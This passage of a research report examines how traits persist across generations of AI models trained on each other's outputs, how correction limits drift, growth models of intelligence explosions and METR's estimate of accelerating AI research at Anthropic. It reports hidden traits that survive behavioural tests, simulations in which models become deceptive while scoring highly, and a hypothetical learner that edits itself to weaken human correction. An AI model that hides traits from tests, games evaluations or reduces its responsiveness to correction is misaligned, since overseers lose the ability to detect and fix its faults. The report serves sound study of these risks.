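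Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, followed such a trait for ten generations. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to favour owls and had it produce number lists. They then trained a fresh copy of the original model on those lists and used each copy's lists to train the next, running the whole chain three times. At each generation they counted how often the model named an owl when asked to choose an animal, and measured how far its internal activity had shifted in the direction typical of teacher models that favour owls.

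| Generation | Answers naming an owl | Internal shift, relative to the teacher |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (the teacher) | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 55.6% | 71–80% |
| 10 | 21.1% | 56–58% |

The trait weakened but persisted. Most of the loss came at the first step, where the training data changed from text about owls to numbers. The original model never named an owl in 300 answers.

When the researchers removed the default system prompt used throughout training, the tenth generation named no owls in 180 answers, but the internal shift was still present on every question. They then measured the difference in internal activity between a tenth-generation model and the original, and added it to the original's activity. With no system prompt, the original now named owls in about 19% of its answers. A model can therefore pass a behavioural test and still have the trait the test was meant to detect.

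Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, give good reasons not to generalise too quickly from these experiments. LoRA reduces the compute needed for training by leaving a model's weights unchanged and training a small set of additional ones. Subliminal learning was strongest when that set was of intermediate size, and it disappeared when the researchers trained all the model's weights. It also depended on the prompt. In one setting, students named wolves in 50.4% of answers with the system prompt used in training but only 12.9% without a system prompt, compared with 8.9% for an untrained model. A laboratory that trains all of a model's weights may therefore face little risk from this channel. However, Cloud and colleagues reliably found the effect in OpenAI models that they trained through the company's own service, and OpenAI doesn't disclose the training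 method that service uses.

Vo and colleagues also chose two of their three chains because the teachers produced plenty of usable number lists. In a fourth chain, the teacher answered mostly in words, so the filter removed nearly all of its answers and the trait disappeared. The results are therefore decent evidence that a trait can last ten generations, but poor evidence of how often that happens.

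Traits also don't seem to keep growing stronger when models are repeatedly trained on their own outputs. *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026) tested this with models that had been given one of seven traits, including flattery, hopelessness and contempt for humanity. The traits usually faded or held steady, and in the rare runs where one grew stronger, the model's writing deteriorated. This matters for forecasting because a trait that damages the model's writing is easier to notice than one that grows without visible side effects.

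Commercial models provide a looser comparison, since people choose the training for each release. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) reports that the values of GPT, Qwen and Llama models became more tightly clustered from one release to the next, most clearly between GPT-2 and GPT-5, but moved in different directions in different models. Newer models may therefore be more self-consistent, which helps to predict how an existing model will behave but not what values the next release will have.

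### Dispositions that never reached the new situation

A model can also behave badly in a new situation because its good behaviour never generalised to it. Improvement makes this more likely, since people give a more capable system tasks that its predecessors never had.

Shao and colleagues gave 25 pairs of tasks to agents that write their own tools. The first task in each pair was harmless, such as unpacking an archive file, and the agent could save whatever tool it wrote. The second was similar, but a security flaw could now do damage, for instance if the archive contained a malicious file path. Across eight leading models, the agents handled the second task unsafely 65.5% of the time on average. Some of these failures came from a flawed tool, and others came from the agent leaving out a safety check when it used a sound one.

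In another example, an agent wrote a tool to find personal details in customer data and then reused it on medical data, where it missed ages and postcodes that could identify patients. This does not show that the agent became less careful, because the second job required a kind of care that the first had not tested.

A model may also have an ability it doesn't use. In one experiment, researchers hid malicious code in popular software projects and asked six models to turn the projects into tools. Even the most cautious model refused only about 7% of the time. When the instructions told it to check for danger first, it refused 69% of the time, so it could often recognise the danger but rarely checked for it unless asked.

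A model's good behaviour on old tasks is weak evidence of how it will behave on new ones. Safety teams can't easily solve this by reading the model's visible reasoning, which is becoming a weaker guide to behaviour. Many agents that share a flawed tool may also all fail in the same way, so a low failure rate among agents that work separately is little reassurance.

### How small losses add up

If 99% of some property, such as a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests, survives each generation, about 61% of it remains after 50 generations (0.99⁵⁰). If 99.9% survives each time, as in Clark's example of a method for controlling AI, about 95% remains. Fifty generations take a little over four years at one a month, and less than a year at one a week.

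This arithmetic depends on three doubtful assumptions: each generation loses the same proportion, the losses are independent, and nobody repairs them.

In the owl experiment, the proportion lost per generation fell over time. Between the first and fifth generations, each model named owls about 86% as often as the one before, and between the fifth and tenth about 93% as often. Extending the earlier rate would have predicted owls in about 14% of answers at generation ten, but the actual figure was 21%. The counts are too noisy to establish the exact pattern, but a mix of fragile and durable parts could produce a slowdown like this. Suppose half of a disposition loses 2% per generation and the other half loses nothing. The first generation keeps 99% overall, as before, but after 200 generations about 51% remains, whereas the compounding formula predicts 13%.

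Losses may also come all at once, as in the customer-service agent's collapse. If each generation has a 1% chance of losing a property completely, the average share retained across many laboratories is still 61% after 50 generations. But about 61 laboratories in 100 will have kept all of it and 39 will have none, and until the loss happens, those 39 look exactly like the others.

Errors are least likely to be independent when every generation faces the same tests. If the tests have a gap, each round of selection favours whatever exploits it, so the errors build up in one direction instead of cancelling out. *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (2026) models this as biological evolution. Under most of the simulated strategies for keeping AI aligned, the population ended up full of deceptive models that scored highly but had little of the value the tests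 were meant to measure. The only approach that improved results on every measure combined evaluators that got better over time with tests that kept changing. A simulation can't establish what will happen in real laboratories, but the Darwin Gödel Machine's missing markers are a small real case of the same process.

Correction works the other way, and even a little of it makes a large difference. Let p be the share of a property that survives a generation, and suppose that people then restore a share c of whatever is missing. If s is the amount present before a generation, the amount afterwards is

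ps + c(1 − ps).

The property settles at the level where the two amounts are equal:

s* = c / (1 − p(1 − c)).

With p at 99% and c at 10%, the property never falls below about 92%, however many generations pass. If c is 1%, it settles at about 50%. A forecast of dispositions therefore depends at least as much on how well people find and repair losses as on how small the losses are.

*SAHOO* (2026) describes a self-improvement method with safeguards of this kind, which monitor how far a system has drifted and check that it still obeys fixed constraints. Performance rose by between 3.8% and 18.3%, depending on the type of task, and the system's score for obeying the constraints stayed above 0.987. There was no comparison run without the safeguards, so the results don't show how much drift they prevented.

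The repair rate c might fall as a system changes. Wang and colleagues imagine a learner that responds both to success at its tasks and to human correction, and that gradually edits itself to give correction less weight. It would keep improving and might pass every behavioural test, while each correction changed it less than the one before. They propose testing for this directly by checking how strongly a system still responds to a batch of corrections, which would measure c before anyone needs to rely on it.

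The formula also assumes that whoever makes the repairs can see what is missing. Some people at AI companies hope to automate alignment research, so that AI systems would find and fix faults in their successors. Conitzer argues that if they automate it completely, building the first automated researcher will be the last alignment work people do. If that researcher has a blind spot, it may pass it on to the systems it corrects and to its own replacement. For the faults it cannot see, c is zero, so the losses compound without correction.

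## Predicting the speed of progress from growth models

How far faults can compound by a given date depends on how many generations fit in before it, and so on how fast AI progresses. Economists who try to forecast that speed usually start from one short equation:

dA/dt = kA^r.

A is a measure of how good AI is, such as how much research a fixed stock of chips can do with the best available software. dA/dt is the rate at which A rises over time t, and the constant k sets the initial pace. The exponent r, the returns to research effort, determines how much faster AI improves as it gets better.

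Dividing both sides by A gives the proportional growth rate, kA^(r−1), which can behave in three ways:

- If r is below 1, the growth rate falls as A rises. AI keeps improving, but each doubling takes longer than the last.
- If r is exactly 1, the growth rate stays at k, and growth is exponential.
- If r is above 1, the growth rate rises with A, and each doubling takes only 2^(1−r) times as long as the one before.

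When r is above 1, the lengths of all the doublings add up to a finite total. The curve therefore goes to infinity at a definite date (a vertical asymptote). Real capabilities presumably won't become infinite, so something the equation leaves out must slow growth before then.

If A starts at 1, the solution is

A(t) = [1 + (1 − r)kt]^(1/(1−r)),

or e^(kt) when r is 1. With k at 1 per year, three similar values of r give these results:

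| Time from the start | r = 0.8 | r = 1.0 | r = 1.2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 months | 1.61 | 1.65 | 1.69 |
| 1 year | 2.49 | 2.72 | 3.05 |
| 3 years | 10.5 | 20.1 | 97.7 |
| 4 years | 18.9 | 54.6 | 3,125 |
| 5 years | 32 | 148 | Infinite |

After six months the highest figure is only 5% above the lowest, and nobody can measure AI capability that precisely. A forecaster doesn't know k exactly either. If k were 1.05 instead of 1, the slowest curve would reach 1.65 after six months, the same as the exponential one. Yet after four years, the highest figure is about 165 times the lowest. Early data therefore do little to show which curve progress is following, and by the time the curves are easy to tell apart, much of the warning time has gone.

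### Where r comes from

Since a short record of A reveals so little about r, economists try to work it out from how much effort past progress took. They mostly use a model that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995, known as semi-endogenous growth:

dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β).

L is the amount of research labour and δ is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much a larger research staff speeds up progress. Economists usually assume it is at most 1, because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find.

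While people do the research, better software does little to increase L. Once AI does all of it, however, software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. L is then C × A, where C is the amount of computing power. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), by the philosopher Toby Ord, puts this into Jones's equation and gets

dA/dt = δC^λ A^(1+λ−β).

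If C stays fixed, this is the original equation with r = 1 + λ − β. Progress speeds up if λ is larger than β, meaning the growing workforce more than offsets the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

Many economists instead report the ratio λ/β. They often call this r too, but it is a different number, so this report uses ρ for it. Both r and ρ pass 1 when λ equals β. ρ is the number of times software doubles in quality each time the total research effort to date doubles.

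Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, explains the two outcomes with a toy example. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and each doubling of software efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many researchers. The first doubling takes two papers. If the next two take six and 18 papers, the three doublings last 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress keeps slowing. If they take only 3 and 4.5 papers, the doublings last 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months, and progress speeds up. If that pattern continued forever, all the doublings together would take eight months.

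AI software can improve quickly even in a fizzle. If software first doubles in a month and ρ is 0.7, the next four doublings would take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so software would still improve about thirtyfold in a little under a year. If ρ is 3, they would take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days. A government would have trouble keeping up in either case, so over the first few months, the starting speed matters more to it than whether ρ is above or below 1.

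### Estimates and how much they can bear

Eth and Davidson estimate ρ mainly from work by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI. Epoch compared how fast software improved in several fields with how fast the number of researchers grew.

| Field | Central estimate of ρ |
| --- | --- |
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming (finding the best plan under fixed constraints) | 1.1 |
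| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Learning by trial and error from less data | 1.6 |
| Solving logical satisfiability problems | 3.5 |

Eth and Davidson consider image recognition the most relevant of these to advanced AI, but the plausible range for ρ there is wide, from 0.8 to 2.4. They then adjust for two things the figures leave out: improvements made after a model's main training, and new abilities, as opposed to cheaper versions of old ones. Each might raise ρ by up to a factor of two, which gives a best guess of about 1 to 4. They reduce this to about 0.5 to 2 because past researchers had ever more computing power to work with, and a process that relied on software alone would not. These adjustments are informed guesses, and each is large enough to move ρ from one side of 1 to the other.

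A later calculation turns such estimates into a speed. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, use estimates for three areas of AI research, with central values of ρ between 1.2 and 1.9. On average λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01, so r is 1.39. (The ratio is also about 1.39, because β is so close to 1.) The calculation then goes as follows:

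1. Each doubling of software quality multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, so the next doubling takes about 76% as long.
2. For progress to become ten times faster, software must double about 8.5 times.
3. Training efficiency now doubles about every 4.5 months through software improvements alone. If that is the length of the first doubling, nine doublings take 4.5 × (1 − 0.76⁹)/(1 − 0.76), or about 17 months.
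4. A year's worth of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks.

Chan and colleagues present this as what would happen if AI fully automated AI research, the estimates continued to hold, and nothing else got in the way. The answer depends heavily on the estimates. With β held at 1, the same arithmetic gives:

| Value of ρ | Each doubling compared with the last | Time until progress is ten times faster |
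| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.73 | 21% longer | Never |
| 1.2 | 13% shorter | About 31 months |
| 1.39 | 24% shorter | About 17 months |
| 1.9 | 46% shorter | About 9 months |

The value of 0.73 is well within the uncertainty. It is the lower end of the 90% range for one of the three areas, and another area's range goes down to 0.38. Only one of the three ranges, 1.07 to 3.21, is entirely above 1.

The average λ of 1.40 also looks too high. It implies that doubling the number of researchers would make progress about 2.6 times faster, although economists normally expect it to less than double the speed because some work is duplicated. One explanation is that computing power grew alongside the research workforce, so some of the progress attributed to researchers came from more chips. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that this could bias ρ upwards. If λ were 1 and ρ stayed at 1.39, the 17 months would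 become about 23.

Other errors could push the estimate either way. The figures are based on training efficiency, but the number of AI researchers a laboratory can run depends on how much compute each one needs to run. They count as researchers only people who have published papers in a field, which misses useful work in neighbouring fields. They also leave out most improvements made after the main training, which suggests that the true value is higher. Economists have tested such models mainly on growth of a few percent a year, so nobody knows whether the models still hold when software doubles every few weeks.

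The 17 months might also be too long, because the calculation starts from today's pace and full automation could raise that pace at once. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's chips can generate about 10¹³ tokens (word fragments) a day. If a researcher's day of work takes about 500,000 tokens, those chips could do the work of 20 million researchers, though the estimate ranges from 2 million to 200 million. This assumes that AI as good as a top researcher would need no more computing power to run than today's AI. Eth and Davidson warn that the first such systems might need thousands of seconds of computing to match one second of an expert's thought, in which case ten million of them would do the work of only a few thousand people. Still, they think the first doubling might take a month or two. If it took one month, progress would speed up another tenfold in about four months.

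All these calculations begin after full automation. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask how strong the feedback is while people still do part of the work. They follow one trip round the loop, from better algorithms to more capable AI, and from there to more research and still better algorithms. The loop sustains an acceleration without extra people or chips if the product of three numbers exceeds 1:

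- The return to research is about 1, because the efficiency of algorithms and the resources devoted to research have both roughly tripled each year.
- The response of capability to better algorithms is about 6.5. Algorithms that are 1% more efficient add about 0.065 points to the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores.
- The response of research to capability is the least certain. For the product to reach 1, each extra point on the index must raise research productivity by about 15%.

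Cunningham and colleagues put the actual figure at about 9% since coding agents came into use, which makes the loop about 60% as strong as it needs to be. This is consistent with an r of 1.39, because that value describes a laboratory where AI does everything. The 9% figure is rough because it rests partly on engineers' own reports of how much AI helps them, but the researchers think it has been rising. Forecasters can track that rise, so the figure is more useful to them than a single estimate of ρ for a situation that does not exist yet.

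### Improvement in steps

The equation treats improvement as continuous, but AI improves in generations. Ord shows how much this matters. If r = 2 and k is 1 per generation, A in the continuous equation starts at 1 and reaches infinity after one generation. If each generation instead adds A² to A all at once, A goes from 1 to 2, 6, 42 and 1,806. This is far faster than exponential growth, but A remains finite at every date.

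Ord proves that a step-by-step process has a vertical asymptote only if its generation times shrink towards zero quickly enough to have a finite sum and A eventually passes every level. Generation times of 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months, halving each time, never total more than 24 months, however many generations follow. Times of 12, 6, 4, 3 and 2.4 months (12 divided by the generation number) also shrink towards zero, but too slowly, so their sum grows without limit. The size of each improvement hardly matters. Adding just 1 to A each time is enough for an asymptote if the generation times halve, but no improvement is large enough to produce one if they don't shrink fast enough.

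Even in a continuous model, growth can be faster than exponential without an asymptote. If dA/dt = A ln A, the growth rate rises for ever, but only slowly. Starting from 2, A reaches about 6.6 after one unit of time, 168 after two and 1.1 million after three, yet it never becomes infinite. Ord regards this as a narrow special case for continuous growth. When growth happens in discrete steps, this is the normal result if improvements keep getting larger but generations cannot get arbitrarily short.

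Generations probably can't get arbitrarily short. A large training run can take three months or more, and a new chipmaking technology can take decades. An agent can rewrite the software around its language model in seconds, but Ord expects such gains to run out quickly if the language model stays the same, much as they do for Yampolskiy's program that speeds up its own code.

Ord therefore thinks that an explosion might have several phases. Progress would be exponential at first, at a speed that people set. It would then accelerate as AI shortens the generation time, and settle into a much faster exponential once that time can't fall any further. Finally, it would level off. If each generation doubles A and the generation time falls from a year to a month, growth would rise from a factor of 2 a year to a factor of 4,096, which would be worrying even without an asymptote.

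This also means that no measurement over a limited period can confirm or rule out an asymptote, which depends on what happens at every later stage. If a laboratory's monthly growth rate rose from 10% to 20% and then 30%, and kept rising in this way, A would follow e^(0.05t²), with t in months, which has no asymptote. Yet many people would conclude from those three figures that r was above 1 and an asymptote was coming. Ord suggests requiring AI companies to report their generation times, which would at least show whether the most important condition was closer to being met.

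The choice of scale can mislead people too. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly when measured by Elo rating, but exponentially when measured by their odds of beating a fixed opponent. A measure can even go to infinity without anything dramatic happening. If a system's success rate on a set of tasks rises from 99% to 100%, the average number of tasks between failures goes from 100 to infinity.

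### What could slow the loop

Amdahl's law, which Anthropic uses to explain why slow tasks hold back a fast laboratory, gives the clearest limit. If AI does a share p of the work s times faster and the rest goes at its old speed, the whole goes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s).

| Share of the work that AI speeds up | AI does it 10 times faster | 100 times faster | Instantly |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
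| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

The tenfold limit at 90% automation already accounts for researchers spending all their time on the remaining 10%. Automating nine-tenths of that remainder would raise the limit from 10 to 100. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) finds that such bottlenecks do not prevent explosive growth if AI takes over tasks fast enough. There is little evidence yet on how fast it will take over the hardest ones.

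Until then, slow tasks could make an acceleration temporary. Cunningham and colleagues imagine that running an AI takes two processes, and that AI can improve only one of them. If each uses half of the total compute, making one a hundred times more efficient reduces the total by only about half. Progress would speed up and then stall, although anyone measuring it during the speedup would have found a feedback loop strong enough to sustain itself. Some processes also start close to their limit. Code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double in speed.

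Computing power may limit progress, because researchers have to test ideas by running experiments that take a lot of it. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 10% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went into final training runs, and the rest went into experiments. Millions of AI systems doing research on a fixed stock of chips might spend most of their time waiting to run experiments.

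More efficient software reduces the compute needed for an experiment of a given size, but it may not let a laboratory run more useful experiments. Suppose a laboratory has enough compute for 100 experiments a year, each a tenth of the size of its largest model. If its software becomes twice as efficient, it can train a larger model with the same chips. If useful experiments must still be a tenth of the size of the largest model, they must grow too, and the laboratory can still run only 100 a year. Chan and colleagues accept that a software-driven explosion may be impossible if experiments have to grow in proportion like this.

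Experiments may not have to be run at large scale. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from experiments that used less than a thousandth of its computing power. Eth and Davidson add that AI researchers could find bugs before running an experiment, stop it as soon as the answer was clear, and choose more informative experiments. These arguments are plausible, but some discoveries bring large gains only at large scale, and small experiments might miss the next one. The transformer, the network design behind modern language models, helps much more when there is plenty of computing power than when there is little.

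**Training time.** If every generation needs a three-month training run, there can be at most four generations a year, however capable the AI researchers are. Laboratories can avoid some of this delay by improving a model after its main training, or by using efficiency gains to shorten the run. If training became 30 times more efficient, for example, a laboratory could cut the run to a third of its length and still put ten times as much effective computing into the model. But efficiency gains used to shorten the run can't also be used to improve the model, so training time is likely to slow an explosion even if it doesn't prevent one.

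Chan and colleagues report that text on the internet is on track to grow too slowly to support even the present rate of AI progress after 2028. In mathematics and programming, AI systems can produce their own training data by attempting problems and checking the answers. Much of AI research is similar, because an agent can change a training method and measure the result. Biology is harder, since an AI that proposes a drug may have to wait for someone to test it. A lack of data might therefore do little to slow AI research while holding back AI's abilities in other fields.

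**Resistance to improvement.** In *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017), the information scientist Sebastian Benthall argued that a system gains little by rewriting its own algorithms. He was arguing against Bostrom, who had described the speed of improvement as effort divided by resistance. Benthall modelled an intelligent system as one that predicts its surroundings by updating its beliefs on evidence. Such a system can't extract information that its data don't contain, however well it rewrites itself. He concluded that resistance to algorithmic self-improvement is high, and that people who worry about superintelligence should pay more attention to who has access to data and storage.

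High but constant resistance delays an explosion without preventing it, because it lowers k and leaves r unchanged. With r at 1.2, a tenfold lower k delays the asymptote from 5 years to 50. To prevent an explosion, resistance must rise fast enough as AI improves to bring r down to 1 or below. As Benthall's model implies, it eventually will if algorithms approach the best possible use of their data, but his argument does not establish how close they are. Algorithms seem to have had plenty of room to improve so far. Between 2012 and 2019, the computing power needed to train an image-recognition system to a given standard fell by a factor of 44. Eth and Davidson also expect that training the first AI able to automate AI research will take far more computing power than a human brain uses while a person grows up, which suggests that better algorithms are possible.

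### What forecasters can take from the models

Growth models are most useful for working out which conditions matter. To judge whether an explosion is likely, a forecaster needs to know how strongly better AI speeds up research, whether experiments must grow along with the largest models, which tasks still need people, and how short a generation can get. AI companies hold most of this information, but a government could ask for it.

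The models also give conditional bounds. For example, if each generation must take three months to train, there can be at most four successive generations in a year. Sceptics and enthusiasts can agree on such a bound even if they disagree about whether its condition will hold.

Forecasters can also estimate which kinds of progress would accelerate first. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* distinguishes feedback through software, better chip technology and the production of more chips. The software feedback should take effect first, because a laboratory can use an improved program almost at once, whereas new chips and factories take years. But it is also the least likely to sustain an acceleration by itself. Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* puts the chance at about 50% for software, 65% for chip technology and 80% for chip production.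 So if software progress stalled, a slower acceleration through hardware could still follow. Cunningham and colleagues add that AI's progress at AI research may accelerate well before its progress at most other work, so an employment minister may have more time than a safety regulator.

The models are much worse at predicting dates. In the worked example, the asymptote comes after 1/((r − 1)k) years. With k at 1, that is ten years if r is 1.1, five years if it is 1.2, and two and a half if it is 1.4. Published ranges for r are far wider than 1.1 to 1.4. In one simulation by Davidson and colleagues, fully automating software research and 5% of research in other sectors leads to a singularity within six years. That estimate depends as much on the assumptions about automation as on the mathematics, and the simulation can't show when full automation will happen.

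The models also cannot show where progress will level off. Because a fixed number of chips can do only so much, r must eventually fall below 1, but past data don't show when. If r is 1.39 and the first doubling takes 4.5 months, as in Chan and colleagues' calculation, software would improve 32-fold in about 14 months and a millionfold in about 19. The last doubling before the millionfold mark would take less than a day, so training time or a shortage of computing power would probably slow progress before then. Someone who forecast the first 14 months perfectly would still not know whether AI was about to level off or to improve by another factor of thousands within half a year.

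## How well progress has been forecast, and what the data show now

Growth models give conditions rather than dates, so officials who need a date mostly turn to people who forecast AI progress by judgement or by extending a trend. These forecasters have both overestimated and underestimated progress by wide margins.

### Forecasts that ran slow and forecasts that ran fast

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a prediction tournament for AI specialists and for generalists with strong forecasting records. One question was when AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. The generalists put the chance of this happening by 2025 at about 2%, and the specialists at about 9%. AI reached that standard in the summer of 2025. One result can't prove a 9% forecast wrong, but both groups typically expected it in 2030 or later.

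People who expected very fast progress in 2025 made the opposite error. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety group Redwood Research, had seen fairly good arguments that AI might manage eight-hour software tasks by that August. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) judged that progress had instead been perhaps 50% faster than its historical rate, with no very large jumps. The scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, also overestimated early progress. In a later self-assessment, the forecasters found that measurable progress in 2025 had gone at roughly two-thirds of the pace they had predicted.

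A year later, the *AI 2027* scenario had gone from too fast to too slow. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Greenblatt expected progress in 2026 to be only 1.15 to 1.3 times as fast as before. METR's November estimate for Anthropic was about twice as fast, which surprised METR's own staff, and Mowshowitz put events several months ahead of the scenario's timeline. A forecaster's latest error is therefore a poor guide to the direction of the next one.

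Simple trend lines have done reasonably well over short periods. METR's time horizon (unrelated to a forecast's prediction horizon) is how long a skilled person takes on tasks that an AI model has a 50% chance of completing. In March 2025 it was about an hour, and it had been doubling about every seven months. Extending that trend to November 2026 gives about seven hours. By then, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, were reporting up to 27 hours for public models. The trend line was too low by a factor of nearly four after 20 months, but only by about two after the first 12 if growth was steady. This comparison is rough because METR had added harder tasks.

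Forecasters have also predicted the order of events better than their dates. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Seventeen described much the same sequence, in which AI first becomes very good at coding, then handles parts of a research project under human direction, and finally runs whole projects itself. Events since then fit the first two stages. Four researchers expected AI to progress from tasks of one or two hours to projects of 40 hours or more, and 27 hours is most of the way to 40.

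The researchers disagreed about what would follow the final stage. Academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than people at the leading AI companies. One person at those companies compared self-improving AI to an event horizon, much as Vinge had. The sample can't show how common either view is, because Field and colleagues chose some of the 182 people they invited for having already written about self-improvement.

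### The length of task AI can complete

Kinniment and colleagues found that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. Small differences in this figure matter a great deal over a few years. If H is today's time horizon and d is the doubling time in months, the horizon after t months is H × 2^(t/d). Starting from 27 hours, two years of growth gives:

| Doubling time | Doublings in two years | Rise | Task length after two years |
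| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3.6 months | 6.7 | about 100-fold | about 2,700 hours, or 16 months of full-time work |
| 7 months | 3.4 | about 11-fold | about 290 hours, or seven weeks of full-time work |

An AI that can do seven weeks of work unaided would be a capable assistant on a research project, while one that can do 16 months could carry out the whole project.

Some of the uncertainty comes from METR's estimates of how long each task takes a person, which are sometimes based on a few attempts and sometimes on no successful attempt at all. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to account for this. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the time horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

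The second error, a factor of 2.3, is about 1.2 doublings, so at the present pace it moves every predicted date by only a little over four months. But the effect of an error in the doubling time grows with the length of the forecast. With an error of up to 10% either way, the hundredfold rise over two years could be anywhere from 67-fold to 170-fold. If growth slowed to the old rate of one doubling every seven months, AI would reach tasks of 2,000 hours, about a year's work, some 21 months later than at the present rate.

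ErnestScribbler could not rule out another source of error, that METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people. If it did, those people would have finished them sooner than the people who did the easier tasks would have. The hard tasks would then look shorter than they are, and the true rate of progress would be faster than the measured one.

The time horizon also mainly covers software tasks whose answers a program can check. Developers can train AI on such tasks by reinforcement learning, which has the model make many attempts and rewards the successful ones. This is harder when nobody can quickly tell whether an attempt succeeded. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR also tried some tasks that need more judgement, and the models did much worse on them. When asked to design new tests of AI, they produced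 none that METR's staff considered useful. They were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. A time horizon of 27 hours therefore doesn't mean that AI can do everything a skilled person can do in three or four days.

### Whether progress at Anthropic has sped up

METR had much better access to evidence for its study of Anthropic. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks between August and October 2026 examining internal data and interviewing around 15 employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

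The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the figures:

| Calculation | Pace since October 2025, relative to before |
| --- | --- |
| Main estimate for Anthropic | 1.9 times |
| 95% confidence interval for that estimate | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Range across other reasonable ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
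| Estimate using models from all developers | 1.4 times |

METR offers two explanations for the lower figure in the last row. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

Faster AI progress does not by itself show that AI caused the speedup. When progress first seemed to accelerate in spring 2026, Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* listed other possible causes. Anthropic might have been catching up with its rivals or increasing its computing power unusually fast, or its models might have learned general skills that helped on many tests at once. Todd doubted that AI was already making researchers productive enough to explain the change.

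METR could check some of this against internal records. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration. METR tentatively estimated that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the current speed-up, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. If the pace is 1.9 times the old one and AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, Anthropic would be progressing at about 1.2 times the old pace without AI's help.

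If AI has doubled overall progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more than that. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much more. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the Anthropic study. The calculation goes roughly like this:

1. Progress comes from both more computing power and better software. AI assistance has sped up only the software part, so that part must have more than doubled. If computing power used to supply between a third and a half of all progress, software must now improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the overall speed-up.
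2. Better software needs both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If both matter equally, the pace of software progress rises with the square root of the amount of work. Making it 2 to 3 times faster therefore takes 4 to 9 times as much work.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the amount of work needed keeps rising. Cotra's final guess is about ten times as much.

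Anthropic's staff report a similar figure of about twelve times. But the match is weaker support than it appears, because people are bad at judging how much AI helps them. In a 2025 trial by METR, experienced programmers believed AI was speeding them up when it made them 19% slower. *METR's developer productivity research* (Bowley, 2026) describes how METR tried to repeat the trial but couldn't form a reliable comparison group, because many programmers were no longer willing to work without AI. In a review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) also found that a survey of the company's staff provided little evidence, partly because the sample was small and the questions were too coarse.

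The doubling is stronger evidence about when AI will automate AI research than about what will happen afterwards. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, now expects full automation sooner, but is only moderately more confident that progress would then keep accelerating. The doubling happened without a matching acceleration in computing power, which counts strongly against some economists' argument that a shortage of computing power for experiments would cancel out nearly all the benefit of extra research work. A shortage could still become serious later, which Davidson always found more plausible.

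The figures also can't show whether the pace is still rising. If progress ran at twice the old rate all year, the average would be about the same as if it rose from 1.5 to 2.5 times that rate. A steady doubled rate might be a one-off gain from new tools, whereas a rising rate would look more like the start of an intelligence explosion.

### What the public could not see

METR writes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". The missing material includes METR's reasons for thinking that AI caused most of the speed-up. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it. Outsiders therefore cannot check whether METR's stated level of confidence is justified.

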